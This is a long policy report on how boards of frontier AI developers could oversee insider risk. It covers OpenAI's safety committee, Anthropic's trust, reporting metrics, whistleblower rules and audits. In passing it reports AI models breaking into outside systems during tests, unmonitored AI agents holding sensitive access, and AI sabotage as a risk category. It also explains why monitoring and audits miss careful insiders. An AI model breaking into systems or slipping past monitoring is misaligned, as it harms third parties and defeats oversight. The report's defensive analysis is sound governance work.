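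In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center. He remains an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates frontier models. According to the Foundation, he will recuse himself at CAISI from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

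In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of permanently losing control of advanced AI at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. His expertise is relevant to the risk of AI agents acting as insiders. The committee would probably rely more on Nakasone for expertise on spies and dishonest staff.

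Christiano's appointment also matters because the Foundation needed, by late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter who did not sit on the company's board. Christiano attends that board only as a non-voting observer. This appears to satisfy Delaware, which asked for at least two such directors, including the SSC's chair. California's text calls for "at least one current NFP [non-profit] director" in addition to the chair. Christiano counts if "current" means serving at the deadline, which seems the more natural reading of a promise about the future, but not if it means serving when OpenAI signed in 2025. The Foundation linked his appointment to the agreements but did not claim that it met this requirement. The second seat is therefore filled in practice, but there is no official confirmation that California accepts it.

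### Criticism of the committee's independence

Not For Private Gain published its criticism of the arrangement in September 2026, before Christiano's appointment. The five signatories work for two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They have long opposed the reorganisation, but they rely mostly on public documents and credit OpenAI with keeping several promises.

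The coalition's complaint about staff is the most serious for insider risk. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. OpenAI could have assigned staff to help the SSC without announcing it, and could settle the question by publishing how many there are.

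If the complaint is right, the Foundation has a way to fix this. Under the California memorandum, OpenAI Group must lend the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, without charge, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. But borrowed employees would return to the managers they had been checking, so the committee would do better to hire outsiders with the Foundation's own money.

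At the same trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the non-profit had staff for AI safety research. He described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition found this troubling and took it as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the Foundation as an overseer. That may read too much into an answer about research staff, but "grantmaking organization" would be a poor description of a body whose committee can block the company's releases.

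The coalition also objected that the boards overlap. In early September, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so nearly everyone supervising the company's directors was supervising themselves. Counting Christiano, two of the Foundation's 11 directors serve only the Foundation. Altman, who sits on both boards, left the SSC in 2024 but still helps govern the non-profit to which it belongs. Directors on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, partly from OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer.

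Business ties add to the concern, as the coalition counted six of the ten directors with commercial links to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY respectively, both of which are OpenAI customers. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer through its Poe service. Under the agreements, OpenAI Group's board decides for itself whether such a relationship compromises a director's judgement.

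The SSC looks better than the full board on this measure. Of the four members OpenAI appointed in 2024, only D'Angelo is on the coalition's list. He could step aside when a decision about a particular model affects Quora, but that would be harder with insider controls, which affect every product a little. The Foundation also has a large financial interest. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put its stake at about 26% of OpenAI, worth $130 billion. If the committee blocks an important release, the Foundation could have less money for grants, which is one reason the mission-only duty matters.

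OpenAI has offered little direct reply. It did not answer when CalMatters asked in 2025 how it would protect the Foundation's independence. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) reports that OpenAI also did not respond in September 2026 when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the summer's agent incidents. Christiano's appointment partly answers the complaint about overlapping boards. He wrote that the other SSC members were taking the risks seriously, but he was only just joining.

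On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general followed the state's earlier questions with a lawsuit against both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack on Hugging Face. California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". The claims are for unfair business practices and public nuisance, so the court may never have to decide whether the SSC did its job. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson told the agency that the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major developer had identified.

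### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main independent check is a body outside the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company announced in 2023. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The Trust itself holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic designed this power to grow in stages, from one director out of five to a majority of the board. The Trust's choices have included Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. When the Trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust now formed a majority.

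A majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive, so the Trust has considerable power in principle, but it exercises that power through the directors it elects. Trustees cannot order a fix, stop a training run or withdraw an employee's access to the weights. The directors could together do all of this, but they owe their duties to the company and do not take instructions from the trustees.

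The Trust's access to information has improved. Anthropic must give it advance notice of certain major corporate decisions, and in April 2026 the company added regular briefings and the right to request outside reviews. ASL-3 leaves a gap for sophisticated insiders, and trustees could request a review of how many employees might exploit it. If the directors ignored the findings, the Trust could replace those it had elected.

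That process would take months, so it is better suited to correcting long-term neglect than to handling an emergency. Anthropic's public description of the Trust also mentions no right for trustees to inspect logs or interview employees themselves. Without that right, they would depend on what managers and the approved reviewer chose to show them.

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also amend the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required share rises as the Trust gains control of more board seats. Anthropic defended this provision as a safeguard for an experimental structure, in case the trustees made serious mistakes. It would also let investors with enough votes weaken the body that is supposed to resist them.

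Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees until he left for the US government in 2024, and few people have served in both arrangements. OpenAI's committee can act on a particular model, but it belongs to a board that includes the chief executive. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of management and can change who sits on the board, but they have no direct control over any model. The committee's powers are more useful for insider risk, because a board may have only days to act on a report of missing weights. A developer could have both, and Anthropic would lose nothing by adding a board committee with the power to halt work.

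### Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX

The other companies that signed the White House Accord have no published equivalent of the SSC. They rely mainly on ordinary board committees, which have many other subjects to cover.

Alphabet long assigned oversight of cybersecurity and legal compliance to its audit committee. In 2024 its shareholders rejected a proposal to add AI oversight to that committee's charter. A year later Alphabet settled a shareholder suit over its antitrust problems by promising to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. That committee would be well suited to oversee insider risk at Google DeepMind, though its members would also have to spend time on competition cases and privacy rules.

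Meta has an Audit and Risk Oversight Committee that covers cybersecurity and a more unusual privacy committee, which it created under a 2019 order from the Federal Trade Commission. The privacy committee's members must be independent, a separate independent committee nominates them, and an outside assessor reports to them every quarter. The order and the $8 billion oversight claim that Meta's directors settled in 2025 arose from the same privacy failures. A similar committee for model security could receive an outside assessor's findings about access to model weights without waiting for managers to summarise them. However, a regulator had to impose the privacy committee, and no regulator has ordered one for AI model security.

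Nvidia also assigns cybersecurity to its audit committee. It publishes the weights of its main family of models, Nemotron, so stolen weights are a smaller danger there than at OpenAI. But an insider could still sabotage a model before it is published, and customers who build on it could inherit the fault.

Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, which owns xAI, and controls most of SpaceX's votes. Any independent committee would work for a board whose members he can replace. It is therefore unclear whether the directors could demand the editing records without his agreement if someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

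Reuters named none of the board committees that the six companies have promised in its report on the December meeting between officials and the White House Accord's signatories. OpenAI could designate the SSC with little change. Anthropic cannot simply use its Trust, because trustees are not directors, though the Trust might qualify under the European Code, which allows "another suitable independent body". Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia could each extend an existing committee's charter in a single board meeting. Either a busy audit committee with one line added to its charter or a new committee with its own staff would meet the Accord's terms.

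In an article on the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee. This would help most at companies whose founders would never create one voluntarily. OpenAI has had such a committee since 2024, but outsiders still cannot tell whether it has any staff. This suggests that the law should also give the committee a budget, a right to original records and power over internal use.

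## The reports and warnings that should reach the board

A committee with staff and a right to original records still has to decide which records it wants. Managers can send directors long monthly reports that omit who can copy the model weights. Directors need a short set of figures at fixed intervals to track trends, and a way to hear urgent news between meetings.

Delaney and colleagues drew up a list of insider indicators for reports to regulators, which also works for directors with a few changes. They suggest a report every quarter, the usual interval for the summaries of internal-use risk that SB 53 requires. They also suggest an update within 14 days if a new model or a serious security incident undermines the company's argument that its internal use is safe. A board committee could receive both, and could read the SB 53 summary before managers send it to California.

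### What the regular figures show

Headcounts show how many people are in a position to do harm. Delaney and colleagues distinguish between people who can send requests to a model, people who can fine-tune it (train it further, which can remove its refusals) and people who can reach the weights. A single total would hide these differences. Even a detailed list can understate the number, because an administrator who is not on it may be able to grant themselves access, and an AI agent may work with the permissions of the employee who started it. It also helps to know how many people used their access in the past 90 days. If 300 engineers can copy the weights and only 35 did anything that required it, the company could probably remove that access from most of the others without slowing anyone's work.

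The number of people with access to helpful-only models is a poor measure of how they use them, since five researchers running automated tests may send more requests than 500 colleagues. The number also depends on what the company counts as helpful-only. Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company might not call a model helpful-only if it lacks only its bioweapon filters, though those are the filters that matter to someone planning a biological attack. Delaney and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about everyone who can use a version with reduced filters. They also ask whether ordinary internal models refuse harmful requests from staff and resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around refusals. If those models don't, keeping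 the helpful-only list short offers little protection, because other staff can get harmful help from the ordinary models.

A report that everyone in a high-risk job passed a background check goes out of date, because each check covers only what was known when the person joined. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and began uploading its files three years later. A developer can repeat the checks when somebody moves to a more sensitive job, but the law limits what it may do with the results. Federal and California law prevent OpenAI from excluding people because of their nationality, as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a syndicated New York Times report, points out. Screening by nationality would also miss a citizen with large debts or a grudge.

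The number of recorded security violations can rise for good reasons. Staff may have started to report mistakes, or a new tool may have found breaches that previously went unnoticed. A fall to zero is more worrying than a modest increase. Delaney and colleagues want companies to include violations with no proven malice. A breakdown by seniority would also be useful, because executives and star researchers are the most likely to get informal exemptions.

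A manager can truthfully tell the board that the company records every interaction with its internal models, even if nobody reads the records. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests from April 2026, but the company began reviewing the transcripts only on 23 July, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress. The board committee therefore needs to know what share of activity the company records, what share a person or program then examines, and which systems the company leaves out.

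Tests that simulate an insider are the best evidence on the list, because they show what happens when someone attempts an attack. Delaney and colleagues recommend penetration tests, in which hired attackers probe the defences, and want some to start with an employee's access and the resources of a foreign intelligence service. A company can still pass by making the test easy, since managers may put the most sensitive cluster off limits or tell the security team which week to expect the test. Most penetration testers look for ways to take files, so the committee should also ask for tests of misuse and sabotage.

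Incident reports cover only what the company noticed. Their most revealing figure is often the time between the insider's first act and its discovery, which was about 19 months in Ding's case. A quarter with no reported incidents may reflect good security, poor detection or a habit of recording serious cases as minor rule-breaking.

### Why alert counts mislead

Many companies use software that looks for unusual behaviour, such as large downloads at night, and managers like to report how many alerts it raised. The board can learn almost nothing from this number about whether the software works.

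Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, two of them malicious, and uses software that catches 90% of malicious staff and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, the software will flag 1.8 malicious employees and about 30 innocent ones. Only about 6% of its alerts will be right, even though it looks very accurate, because innocent employees vastly outnumber malicious ones.

The table compares this software with two alternatives.

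| Software | Innocent people flagged | Guilty people flagged | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 30 | 1.8 | 32 | 6% |
| Catches nobody, wrongly flags 1% | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 3 | 1.8 | 5 | 38% |

If the software stopped catching malicious staff, the committee would see 30 alerts instead of 32 and would have no reason to suspect a problem. The third version looks much better, but companies usually reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, which also makes it miss more malicious staff.

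Directors should ask for detection tests instead of alert counts. In these tests, a small trusted team simulates theft, misuse and sabotage without warning the monitoring staff, and the committee learns how many attempts the staff caught and how quickly. Even if the staff catch 18 of 20 simulated thefts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, and a real thief may be more careful than the testers. The committee also needs the false alarm rate, because monitoring software can catch more thieves by flagging more innocent people.

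Delaney and colleagues ask for both rates for AI monitors that look for misbehaving models. For human insiders, they ask only whether the company uses such monitoring and, if privacy law allows, how many people it flagged. A committee that copied their list unchanged would therefore not receive the two rates for insider monitoring, which are more useful than the number of people flagged.

### Who should see the details

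Delaney and colleagues want regulators to receive the insider figures in a confidential annex because the access criteria, monitoring methods and vetting process could all help a malicious employee plan an attack. For the same reason, companies rarely publish penetration test reports.

A malicious employee could learn as much from an internal copy. In April 2026 Anthropic released a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview with some passages redacted, and made those passages available to its technical employees in general. Such broad access helps because many knowledgeable people can challenge the company's claims about a model, but it would be a bad way to circulate a list of unmonitored systems. The chief security officer could send the insider annex directly to the committee and keep a record of everyone else who has a copy.

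Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to compare developers. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, lawmakers removed assessments of internal models from the bill's public disclosure requirements, so the state receives summaries in confidence. Some of this information is less sensitive than the rest. For example, an attacker gains little from knowing that 40 people can copy the weights, so companies could publish that figure and keep the names and monitoring methods secret.

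### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are a useful example of what a committee might receive, although they are mostly about AI models. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers all the company's models, including those that only employees use. For each danger, it describes what the models can do, which safeguards exist and how much risk remains. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months.

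The report's four main risk categories are sabotage, automated research, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. None is about dishonest staff. "Sabotage" here means tampering by an AI model, so a director who saw Anthropic rate the risk as "very low but not negligible" could mistake this for a judgement about employees. The report discusses human insiders in an appendix on weight security, where Anthropic admitted the limits of ASL-3. Some of the monitoring described in other appendices, such as checks on proposed code changes, might also catch a dishonest engineer.

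The next report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed review by the blogger Zvi. He was pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic disclosed that it could have kept quiet, including a case in which unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring them. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights the company's statement that its offline monitoring (review of stored records) did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

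The public learns from this that a gap exists. A director needs to know how many employees it involves, what they can reach and when managers will close it. The Next Web notes that the public version also redacts an incident. The board should be able to read the full account.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote it was less confident than before in its assessment of a strong internal model it had no plans to release, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If the company cannot measure how much a model has improved, it also cannot tell how much the model would help a malicious employee.

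A long report may still be wrong. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding on automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not, according to Zvi and The Next Web.

Periodic reports are also slow. The August edition covered events up to 15 July. If Anthropic took the full six months to produce the next one, an incident on 16 July would not appear until February 2027.

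### News that cannot wait for a meeting

A board should decide in advance which events managers must report immediately. During a crisis they will want to wait until they are certain, and by then the thief may have finished. One possible set of rules, building on the division of responsibility described earlier, would be:

| Event | Who tells the committee's chair | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone may have copied weights or tampered with a safety test | Chief security officer | Immediately, without waiting for proof |
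| Somebody accuses an executive | Whoever receives the accusation | Immediately |
| A manager asks staff to remove bad news from a board report | Head of internal audit | Immediately |
| Staff halt a training run because they suspect sabotage | Chief risk officer | Within a day |
| Monitoring of the weights fails, or someone switches it off | Chief security officer | Within a day |
| More people have access than the published framework allows | Head of internal audit | Within a week |

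Only a short list of events should trigger an urgent message to the chair, because directors who receive such messages every other day will soon stop treating them as urgent. Another director should receive the same messages, in case the chair is unavailable or under suspicion.

Some reports should reach the board before anything goes wrong. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers write a system card, a summary of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, before employees start using the model. The company would share the card with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. If the committee also received a copy, it could ask who was about to get access while there was still time to shorten the list.

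Written rules work better if the chief security officer also meets the committee alone. The New York Stock Exchange already requires the audit committees of its listed companies to meet separately with managers, internal auditors and outside auditors. Having to request such a meeting would signal that something is wrong, so the committee should schedule one every quarter whether or not there is anything to discuss. It can ask what the security chief requested and did not get, and whether anyone tried to change the quarterly figures. The answers will be more candid if the chief executive cannot dismiss the security chief without the committee's consent.

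These meetings depend on the security chief's honesty and competence. Directors should sometimes also speak to the engineers who review the logs, because those engineers may know that a reassuring figure in the board report covers only half the company's systems.

### OpenAI's 2023 breach and the security memo

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The Star, relying on two anonymous sources, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The hacker was apparently an outsider, but the breach raised questions about how warnings reach a board, and those questions apply equally to threats from insiders.

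OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not alert the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign state. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* and ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, which both draw on the New York Times, add that the executives informed the board. Neither article describes what the directors asked or did in response.

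After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo. He argued that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The directors therefore had both the executives' view that this breach was no threat to national security and Aschenbrenner's view that a more capable attacker could take far more.

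The executives' position was easier to defend in 2023 than it would be now. The Star reports that studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines. But the executives had also judged who the hacker was without help from the FBI. A board with its own specialists could have checked that judgement and asked how far a state-backed hacker would have got.

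OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information and that the real motive was political. A spokesperson said OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", but that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Fortune (2024) also reported the breach and the memo, but the public evidence does not show why he was dismissed.

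Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees saw a colleague warn the board about security and later lose his job. Some may have decided to keep their own concerns to themselves. A board can reduce this risk by having independent directors review any proposed dismissal of someone who has warned it in the past year or so. The company could still dismiss someone who had leaked secrets, but it would first have to show the evidence to people outside management.

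### Anonymous reports under SB 53

California now gives some employees a protected way to raise concerns like these. Section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires large frontier developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. It is open to employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and who believe in good faith that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk or has violated SB 53's rules for frontier developers.

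The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this quarterly sharing as the channel's most important feature, because directors can see both what employees are worried about and whether managers respond. A quarter is too long to wait for news of a theft, so urgent reports need to go to the committee's chair immediately.

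If an officer or director is accused of wrongdoing in a report, the statute makes an exception to the duty to share the report with that person. However, the exception does not expressly forbid anyone to tell them, and the other officers must still receive the report within the quarter. An accused chief executive can dismiss those officers. Sending such a report to the committee's chair on the first day would at least let independent directors secure the evidence before the quarterly update goes out.

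Employees who report a danger on reasonable grounds are also protected from retaliation. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which the Institute for Law & AI calls meagre for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

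The law has larger gaps in who and what it covers. The institute notes that courts could read "covered employee" to include everyone who works on information security, or only part of a safety team. The rules do not protect contractors, whom developers often use to test models. An employee may also use the anonymous channel in good faith but without the "reasonable cause" that the rule against retaliation requires. If managers then discovered who made the report, the employee might have no claim under this section.

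SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. An engineer who reported a colleague for using an internal model to hack a hospital would therefore probably have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of the law. An engineer who knew that more people could copy the weights than the published framework allowed would be in a stronger position, because the older law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 to the authorities.

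It is unclear whether these rules would have protected Aschenbrenner's memo if they had existed in 2023. His work might have made him a covered employee, but a general argument that security is too weak may not describe a "specific and substantial danger". The section also protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who can investigate, but it does not name the board. Directors arguably qualify as people with authority over the employee, but a court might have to decide.

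Boards can go beyond the legal minimum by opening the channel to contractors and all staff, and by letting them report any suspected theft, misuse or sabotage without having to estimate how many people it might kill. Delaney and colleagues also recommend a confidential way for employees to report that someone is trying to recruit or coerce them. An engineer threatened by a foreign agent needs help quickly, and may not think of reporting the threat as whistleblowing.

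In February 2026 Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting violations of its safety policy and let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. This should help people who have noticed something odd but are not ready to accuse anyone. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, whistleblowing specialists Ganz and Koch cite research finding that companies improve their internal policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. California's handling of the first reports may therefore influence how well developers' own channels work.

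### Monitoring staff without silencing them

Monitoring also harms innocent people. If the software in the earlier example ran every month and made mistakes at random, it would wrongly flag about 340 of the 2,998 innocent employees at least once in a year. Each of them could face questions, a delayed promotion or the suspicion of colleagues. A small trained team should check the alerts before an employee's manager hears about them, and delete those with an innocent explanation after a set period.

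Whistleblowers are especially likely to set off false alarms, because someone preparing a complaint may download documents, criticise management and talk to a lawyer or journalist, much as a thief with a grievance might. A company that wanted to identify its critics could use its insider programme as an excuse to read their messages. Under SB 53, a judge considering a temporary order against retaliation must consider the chilling effect on other employees.

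Privacy law restricts monitoring too, especially of staff in Europe. Delaney and colleagues ask for statistics on flagged employees only as far as employment and privacy law allows. Even anonymous statistics can identify someone. For example, if a board report mentions one flagged contractor in a small Dublin office, several readers will know who it is.

The best compromise is to monitor the models more closely than the people. A company can record every use of a helpful-only model, every change to training code and every attempt to open the weight files, while leaving employees' private messages alone unless it has specific grounds for suspicion. Those who can copy the weights would accept more monitoring than those who can only send requests to a model. The drawback is that a plan to steal weights may show up in someone's messages long before they move any files, and model logs would not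 have revealed Ding's undisclosed job in China. But colleagues often notice a second job or a sudden grievance before any software detects it, and they are more likely to mention it if they trust the company not to misuse what it learns.

That trust depends on keeping the reporting channel separate from the security team. Staff should be able to use it from a personal phone, since the company may log everything they do on a work laptop. The people who run the monitoring should not be allowed to try to identify who wrote an anonymous report. The committee can check how well the channel works by asking each year how many reports arrived, how long they took to resolve and how many of the staff who gave their names still work at the company. If reports stop soon after managers expand the monitoring, the directors should commission an anonymous staff survey to find out why.

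## Internal audit and outside assessors

Most of the figures a board committee sees come from the managers whose work the figures measure. The head of infrastructure counts who can copy the model weights, and the chief security officer reports how often the monitoring catches a simulated theft. Either manager can be honest and still be wrong, so directors need someone who does not answer to that manager to check the figures against the computer systems themselves. Internal auditors can do this all year because they work inside the company. Outside assessors usually see less, but managers cannot promote or dismiss them.

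### What internal auditors can check

Listed companies, banks and public bodies have long had internal auditors, but seven of the 12 AI developers that Stelling and colleagues graded gave internal auditors no role in their safety frameworks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could add this role and meet the European Code's requirement for assurance.

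Audits fall into three types, covering models, the systems around them, and governance. A model audit tests what a model can do and whether users can get around its refusals. A system audit covers access permissions, logs, monitoring and incident response. A governance audit looks at who makes decisions and whether they follow the company's rules.

A board learns the most about insiders from system audits, since a model's refusals do little to stop staff. System audits also cost less than model audits, because ordinary IT auditors already know how to test permissions and logs. Their findings stay valid longer, whereas a new jailbreak can quickly make a model audit out of date.

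Governance audits are the cheapest, since auditors mostly read documents and interview people, but they can be falsely reassuring. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written incident procedures in 2017, when attackers broke in through a flaw the company knew about but had not fixed. An AI developer's minutes could likewise show a thorough discussion of insider risk every quarter while the access list kept growing. Auditors can guard against this by picking one of the committee's decisions, such as an order to shorten the list, and checking whether anyone carried it out.

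Two of the paper's sample tests would help against sabotage. Auditors can search the history of the training code for unapproved changes, and confirm that the company released the same version of a model that staff tested for safety. Neither test would catch a saboteur whose colleague had approved the harmful change without reading it closely.

Internal auditors cannot examine everything, so they rate the company's risks and concentrate on the highest. In an invented example from Gomez and colleagues, theft of weights by a foreign state scores 15, while misuse of an unreleased model inside the company scores 8 and has no date of last assessment. Their sample plan allots 280 days to hacking evaluations, safety filters and incident response, and none to either of those risks. Real auditors could easily do the same, because they base their ratings partly on past incidents and cannot count what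 an undetected insider has done. The board approves the plan, so its committee can insist on an audit of staff misuse whatever the score.

### In-house, outsourced or shared auditors

A chief audit executive normally leads internal audit and reports directly to the board. At an AI developer, the committee should also set that person's pay and approve any decision to dismiss them, since the chief executive may dislike what the auditors find.

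Employees make effective auditors because they know how engineers actually work, can track a repair for months, and don't need to take sensitive records out of the building. But outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. The few people who understand both training clusters and auditing are also likely to come from the teams they would examine. Engineers should not, for example, audit a permission system they designed the year before.

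An outside firm can start quickly, has mature methods and can compare the developer with other clients. But it knows less about the developer's habits, has to be shown a lot of sensitive material, and may hope to sell consultancy to the managers it is checking. Monzo, a British online bank, began with a fully outsourced audit team, moved to a shared one and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

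Gomez and colleagues prefer the shared arrangement, in which a chief audit executive on the payroll brings in specialists when needed. This suits insider risk well because hired penetration testers could attempt a theft while only the company's own auditors saw the full list of unmonitored systems. The main drawback is that employees and contractors may each assume the other is following up on an unfinished repair.

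Any auditor's conclusions depend on what the company lets them see. Organisation charts and policies show what managers intend, and written procedures show whether the controls make sense on paper. Only interviews, incident records, logs and systems show whether the controls work. For example, an auditor who can read a rule that access expires after 90 days but cannot inspect the accounts does not know whether the rule is followed. Professional standards let auditors give "limited" rather than "reasonable" assurance in this situation, and a committee should ask which it is getting.

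High-risk subjects are usually audited once a year, but a company may release several models in that time. After an incident, auditors can do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, though it normally gives only limited assurance. A program could also easily check permissions every night by comparing the access list with the approved names. Someone would have to audit the program, since an insider who could edit it could hide an account.

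### One audit of access to the weights

Suppose a developer's published framework allows 40 people to copy the weights, and the board committee has asked internal audit to check.

The chief audit executive first sets the scope of the audit. The auditors examine who can copy the weights of any model, including unreleased and retired ones, and whether anyone would notice. They also examine backup copies, the accounts that AI agents use, and administrators who could grant themselves access. They leave harmful use of models through ordinary requests to a separate audit, and say so in the report so that no director assumes they have covered it.

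The auditors read the framework and the approval rules, then take the list of permissions directly from the storage system instead of asking the head of infrastructure for it. The list has 300 names, and they compare all of them with the approval and personnel records. A random sample of 60 would be faster to check, but if 13 of the 300 had no valid approval, the sample would miss all 13 about one time in 20. Of the 260 extra people on the list, 170 have moved to other projects and kept their access. The other 90 belong to a group that a manager created for a deadline two years ago.

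Next, penetration testers use an ordinary engineer's account to copy a harmless file as large as a set of model weights. They do this five times, and security staff notice once. The auditors also find that nobody has opened the download log for seven months. The company deletes entries after 60 days, so the auditors cannot tell whether any of the 260 people took something more than 60 days ago. In Gomez and colleagues' sample finding, a company had similarly deleted records before investigators needed them. Google could reconstruct Linwei Ding's uploads from the previous year because it had kept its records.

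The finding might look like this:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| What the auditors found | 300 people can copy the weights, against a published limit of 40; staff caught one of five test copies; nobody reviews the log |
| Why it matters | The company is breaking its framework, and a thief would probably escape notice |
| Cause | Access does not end when people change projects |
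| Repairs | Remove the 260 people; make access expire after 90 days; review downloads daily; keep logs for two years |
| Managers' response | They agree, but the head of research wants to keep 35 of the 260 until a project ends |
| Owners and deadlines | Head of infrastructure, five working days for access and 30 days for expiry; chief security officer, 30 days for the logs |
| Proof of repair | Auditors take a new list from the system and repeat the test copies |

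The committee meets privately with the chief audit executive before it questions managers. It accepts the 35 exceptions for 30 days, provided the chief security officer approves each one. It asks a lawyer whether the company must report or correct anything under SB 53, and orders a search of the remaining logs for signs of theft. The minutes record each order with a name and a date.

On the sixth working day, the auditors take a new list and find 75 names, as agreed. When the exceptions expire, they find 47. Managers call the repair essentially complete, but seven people still have access that the framework does not allow. The committee can withdraw their access that day, or approve a higher published limit and explain why. It should not close the finding just because the number has fallen sharply. Three months later, the testers attempt five more copies. Six months later, the auditors check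 the list again, because the next urgent project will create a reason to add people.

### Four levels of outside assurance

Even if internal auditors did all of this well, they might not convince a customer or a regulator, who would have only the company's word for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal auditors are not independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. It proposes that outside organisations with access to confidential information audit the whole company.

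An accurate audit of a single product can still mislead, because protections can vary within a company. A developer's public chatbot may have strong filters while an internal research model has none, or the company may protect its customer accounts better than its model weights. Brundage and colleagues include sabotage and insider threats among the security risks that auditors should cover.

The paper's four levels of assurance differ in how much auditors verify for themselves. It describes what each level would reveal about a company's mistakes or deception, and the table below applies those descriptions to insiders.

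| Level | Time and access | What auditors might learn about insiders | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks or a few months; requests to one system, and some documents | That the written security policy plainly contradicts the company's public promises | Nearly everything staff do with their access |
| 2: moderate | Several months; internal records, past incidents and staff interviews | That 300 people can copy the weights instead of 40, if the auditors sample that control | A careful thief, and faults in systems outside the sample |
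| 3: high | Several years; any system, decision or relevant employee | That managers regularly bypass approvals, or that somebody has run a large unauthorised training job | An insider who has also compromised the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | That somebody is secretly running a model with its safeguards removed, even on a small scale | A completely new way of evading the checks |

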